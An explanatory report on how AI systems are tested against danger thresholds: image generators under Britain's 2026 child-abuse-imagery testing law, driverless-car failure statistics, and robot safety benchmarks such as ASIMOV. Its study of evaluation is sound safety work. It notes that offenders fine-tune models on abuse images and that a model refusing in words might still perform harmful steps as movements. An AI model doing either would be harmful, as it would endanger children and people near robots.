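Testing a system against a threshold requires four things: a danger that testers can name, a way to bring out the system's best performance, a safe substitute task, and someone who controls release. Biological models make all four hard to meet, while image generators, driving systems and robots each present one main difficulty. Testing an image generator can produce the illegal material the test is meant to prevent. The danger of a driving system lies in rare failures that nobody triggers on purpose. For a robot, it is hard to list in advance which actions are dangerous.

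### Image generators and the law

The most serious question about an image generator is whether it can make child sexual abuse imagery. The law already defines the danger, and a plain request may be enough to reveal the ability. But unlike a hacking test that ends with a harmless flag, a successful test produces an illegal image that may resemble a real child. Creating such an image is a crime in Britain, and deleting it does not undo the offence. *Child sexual abuse imagery produced by AI*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reported that this liability had kept developers from testing their models at all.

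A more thorough test produces more illegal images. Suppose a model complies with one forbidden request in 1,000. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without an illegal image to rule out a rate that high, and this model would produce about three illegal images in that many attempts.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception under which ministers would authorise AI developers and charities to check models before release (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The Home Office minister Lord Hanson extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

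The change became law when the Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the Act takes effect. But the Act does not itself authorise anyone to test. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess these image generators for purposes such as testing. A company without this permission still takes the legal risk. The Act also makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised for making abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. This offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for that purpose, not at ordinary developers.

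Developers without permission have to test indirectly. They can search the training data for abuse images by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, but this misses new images. Even a model trained on data without abuse images may be able to generate them by combining things it learned separately.

The other indirect test therefore checks each concept separately. Testers can lawfully check whether a model makes sexual images of adults and whether it depicts children in ordinary scenes. A model that can do only one is less likely to be able to combine them. If it can do both, a cautious developer should assume that it can combine them and add safeguards, without making the image to find out.

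Both tests cover only the model as the developer releases it. Offenders train off-the-shelf models further on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery online, found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. An offender can therefore put back a concept that a developer left out, much as researchers put viral data back into Evo 2. Repeating OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning experiment here would require training on abuse images and would reveal little, because offenders have already shown that this kind of training works.

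The IWF welcomed authorised testing as potentially "a vital step". Some campaigners argued that more was needed, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. One response quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* called for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". This is a strong objection to voluntary testing, because developers that expect bad results have the least reason to volunteer.

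Authorised testers would add to the supply of illegal images, but in small numbers and under controlled conditions. The IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025, so a test that stops one capable model from being released without safeguards could easily prevent more images than it creates.

### Why a failure rate differs from an ability

For driverless cars, the important measure is how often they crash in ordinary use, which is closer to propensity than to capability. Testers don't need to elicit the ability to crash, because every car can.

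Testers have to count a self-driving car's failures over a very long distance to learn whether it is safer than a human driver. One crash is weak evidence, and one safe journey is even weaker, whereas a single break-in is enough to prove that a model can hack.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The rest follows the rule of three, with each mile as an independent trial. For 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse than this, the chance of n miles without a death must fall to 5 per cent:

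(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about twelve and a half years to meet the standard if it caused no deaths. With one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles.

Other claims need far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

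| What the miles should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

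Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate with about a seventieth of the driving it would need to measure its death rate. The injury rate is an imperfect substitute for the death rate, since a car could avoid minor collisions and still handle the rarest and worst situations badly.

Deliberate attacks are an exception. Kalra and Paddock mention the risk of crashes caused by hackers. Millions of safe miles are no evidence against that risk, because hackers would search for a car's weaknesses rather than wait for them to appear. Testers therefore have to search as hard as an attacker would.

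### What replaces elicitation for cars

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation and other methods, along with pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence accumulates.

Simulation comes closest to elicitation, because testers can choose the hardest cases instead of waiting for them. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in the driver's place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructions cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they don't test for mistakes that only software would make.

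Staged permits limit the harm while evidence builds up. California has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. A regulator can therefore approve a car on incomplete evidence and withdraw the approval later.

Delaying deployment can also cause harm, which is easier to measure for driverless cars than for most dangerous capabilities. More than 32,000 people died on American roads in 2013. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that driverless cars deployed early might improve faster and save more lives overall, though a backlash after a bad crash could halt the industry.

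Companies continue to report crashes after they release a driving system. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own comparison with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure works out to about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer in front-to-rear collisions.

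That distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not establish whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and even a record of no deaths would have fallen just short of the 95 per cent standard. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths and does not report them as a separate category. It also pools miles from many versions of its software, so there is much less evidence about the newest version alone.

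An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a smaller advantage over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Their figure for injury crashes is close to Waymo's, which makes both more credible.

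IIHS could not make the comparison for any other company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS considers the current system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

Waymo judges each new version against criteria set in advance and supports the release decision with a safety case. It uses these crash statistics afterwards to check whether that process worked, not as its test for release. Google DeepMind follows a similar release process when a language model reaches one of its critical levels, but Waymo later gets millions of miles of evidence about whether its judgement was right.

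### Safety tests for robots

A robot that lifts a box safely in an empty warehouse may injure someone with the same movement in a kitchen, so a developer cannot list every dangerous action in advance. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's description of a robot model, calls the common-sense constraints of working around people "innumerable".

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark, which used written scenarios based on hospital injury reports. The paper also tested whether written rules improved a model's judgement. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6 per cent when given Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and 94.7 per cent when given one of the generated sets of rules.

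Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They used emergency-room reports and industrial safety standards to generate new scenarios, pictures and short videos, and had people supply the correct answers. In the part on physical limits, for example, a model is told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms and must point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely lift.

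| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | Size | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written injury scenarios | 319 scenarios | Three leading models named the likeliest injury 92% of the time on average; the best score for judging an action's effect was 74% |
| Videos of developing accidents | 287 videos | Accuracy was 27% lower than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro timed its intervention to within half a second in 56% of videos |
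| Physical limits of a robot | 164 pictures | Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at describing danger in words than at recognising it in video. They are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current robots, but the difference between text and video is a reason not to rely on written tests.

All the models did better when they had more time to think, and smaller models generally did worse than large ones. In a test for dangerous knowledge, testers use the highest settings to avoid missing an ability. But a robot may have to react immediately using a small onboard model, so testing a large model with a long thinking time would make the robot look safer than it is. Testers should use the model and thinking time that the robot will have.

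The benchmark is also too small to show that serious errors are rare. If a model got all 164 pictures right, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. At that rate, a robot that made 1,000 such choices a day could make 18 mistakes. Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which their human raters disagreed, which gives cleaner answers but leaves out some of the hardest cases to judge. The models only answered questions or pointed at pictures, so the test put nobody at risk but did not show how a robot would move.

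Google DeepMind's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to real operation. It measures whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The company says its latest planning model is better at noticing people nearby and stopping the robot if someone comes too close.

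*ARC* (2026), which proposes a wider system for governing robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient. A good score does not certify the whole machine or determine what a given robot may do at a given site. This seems right, because the danger depends partly on the robot's weight, its tools and the people around it, which the model's developer may never see.

### The language model inside the robot

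Gemini Robotics 2 uses one model to plan the task and talk to people, and another to turn the plan into movements. Google DeepMind built the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on its general language model Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the planner's training data included the data used to train that model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) refers readers to the language model's documentation for the planner's known limitations.

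The robot therefore gets much of what the language model knows, including anything dangerous. A developer can start from the language model's test results, but has to repeat the important tests because further training may have changed the model's abilities and refusals. Google DeepMind reports that the planner follows the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does, but those rules mainly concern what a model writes. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure might still carry it out if asked for a series of harmless-looking movements, so testers also need to check its actions.

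Google DeepMind forbids customers from using its robot models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. The ban reduces the risk from honest users, but a person who intends harm will ignore it.

A language model can also gain physical abilities without a humanoid body. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, from 2026, describes a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device gets a driver, which is software that translates the agent's commands, and a file describing what the device can do and which safety limits the driver enforces. A limit might cap a robot arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

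Limits in the driver are useful because an agent does not always think before each movement. In one test, Claude learned by trial and error to align a laser, then wrote a program that did the whole job without further reasoning. A limit that depended on Claude's judgement at every step would have had no effect while that program ran.

But a driver that limits how fast an arm moves does not screen experiments for their purpose, so a machine that dispenses liquids could stay within every limit while making something toxic. In the biological laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people had to do the physical work themselves, and AI gave them no clear advantage. An AI agent that runs the equipment could supply some of the skill they lacked, so a trial without such equipment may understate the danger.

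These agents still cannot do many things. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples was causing errors, which Claude had not recognised as a physical problem. Anthropic says experts still need to oversee the work, and it is using the preview to build further safety evaluations before making the standard open source. Because the standard works with any model, tests of Claude alone will not show how safely other agents would use it. The EU's Machinery Regulation will add an outside check on part of this from 20 January 2027, when it begins to cover safety functions that rely on AI.

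### Which steps carry over

| Step | Image generators | Driving systems | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the danger | Carries over; the law defines it | Carries over as a rate of deaths and injuries | Carries over in part; the danger varies with the machine and the place |
| Bring out the best performance | Carries over only with legal permission, and not to training on abuse images | Does not carry over, except for deliberate attacks; simulation and counted miles replace it | Carries over for dangerous knowledge; safety judgement needs realistic settings instead |
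| Use a safe substitute | Weak; training data and separate concepts give only indirect evidence | Carries over in part, through simulation and less serious crashes | Carries over in part; pictures and videos do not show how a robot will move |
| Control release | Carries over for online services, but not for downloadable models | Carries over well, because regulators can suspend a fleet | Divided between the model's developer, the robot's maker and the site's operator |

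Writing down, before release, what evidence would justify releasing a model is the step that transfers best to these systems. Waymo does this without a capability threshold, and a developer of image generators could do it by deciding not to offer for download any model that can produce both component concepts.

Robots will probably need both kinds of test, because a robot can hurt someone by accident and also help a person who means harm. For accidents, regulators could copy the reporting system for cars but fix its main flaw from the start by requiring companies to report how many hours their robots work as well as how many people the robots injure.
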